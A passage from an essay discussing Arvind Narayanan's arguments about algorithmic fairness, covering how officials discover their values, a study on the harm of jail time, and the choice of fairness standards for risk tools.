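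Narayanan also doubts that officials can state their values before they choose a policy. He relies on the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who argued in 1959 that administrators usually discover what they value by comparing specific policies. The benefit agency might sincerely say that it values equal error rates, then change its mind when it sees that they put 120 more honest people under review. This is a problem for flowcharts, which start with questions about values, and for machine learning, which requires an explicit goal. If officials do not supply one, the people building the system may choose whatever is technically convenient.

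Evidence can sometimes inform such a comparison. Narayanan describes a study in which Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of various crimes and spending various periods in jail. The answers implied that even a short time in jail is a grave harm, and that no existing risk tool can identify defendants dangerous enough to justify detention. That conclusion matters more to a defendant than whether the tool's mistakes fall equally on each race. But it rests on the value judgement that a court should base its threshold on people's preferences about their own lives.

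Narayanan thinks questions such as how far Amazon should go to offset past injustice belong in democratic politics, including public debate outside elections. He warns that even a very well-argued measure will meet fierce resistance if the public finds it unacceptable. That is a good reason for campaigners to persuade people, but an unpopular measure could still be the right one.

His challenge widens the choice of standards but does not remove it. An organisation that stops judging its algorithm in isolation still has to decide how much to spend on appeals, which harms to count and whose treatment to compare. Even the finding about Kentucky depends on comparing release rates by race, which is a fairness measure applied to courts instead of scores. A critic could object that the researchers should have compared only defendants who posed the same risk, and the researchers would then have to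 defend their choice.
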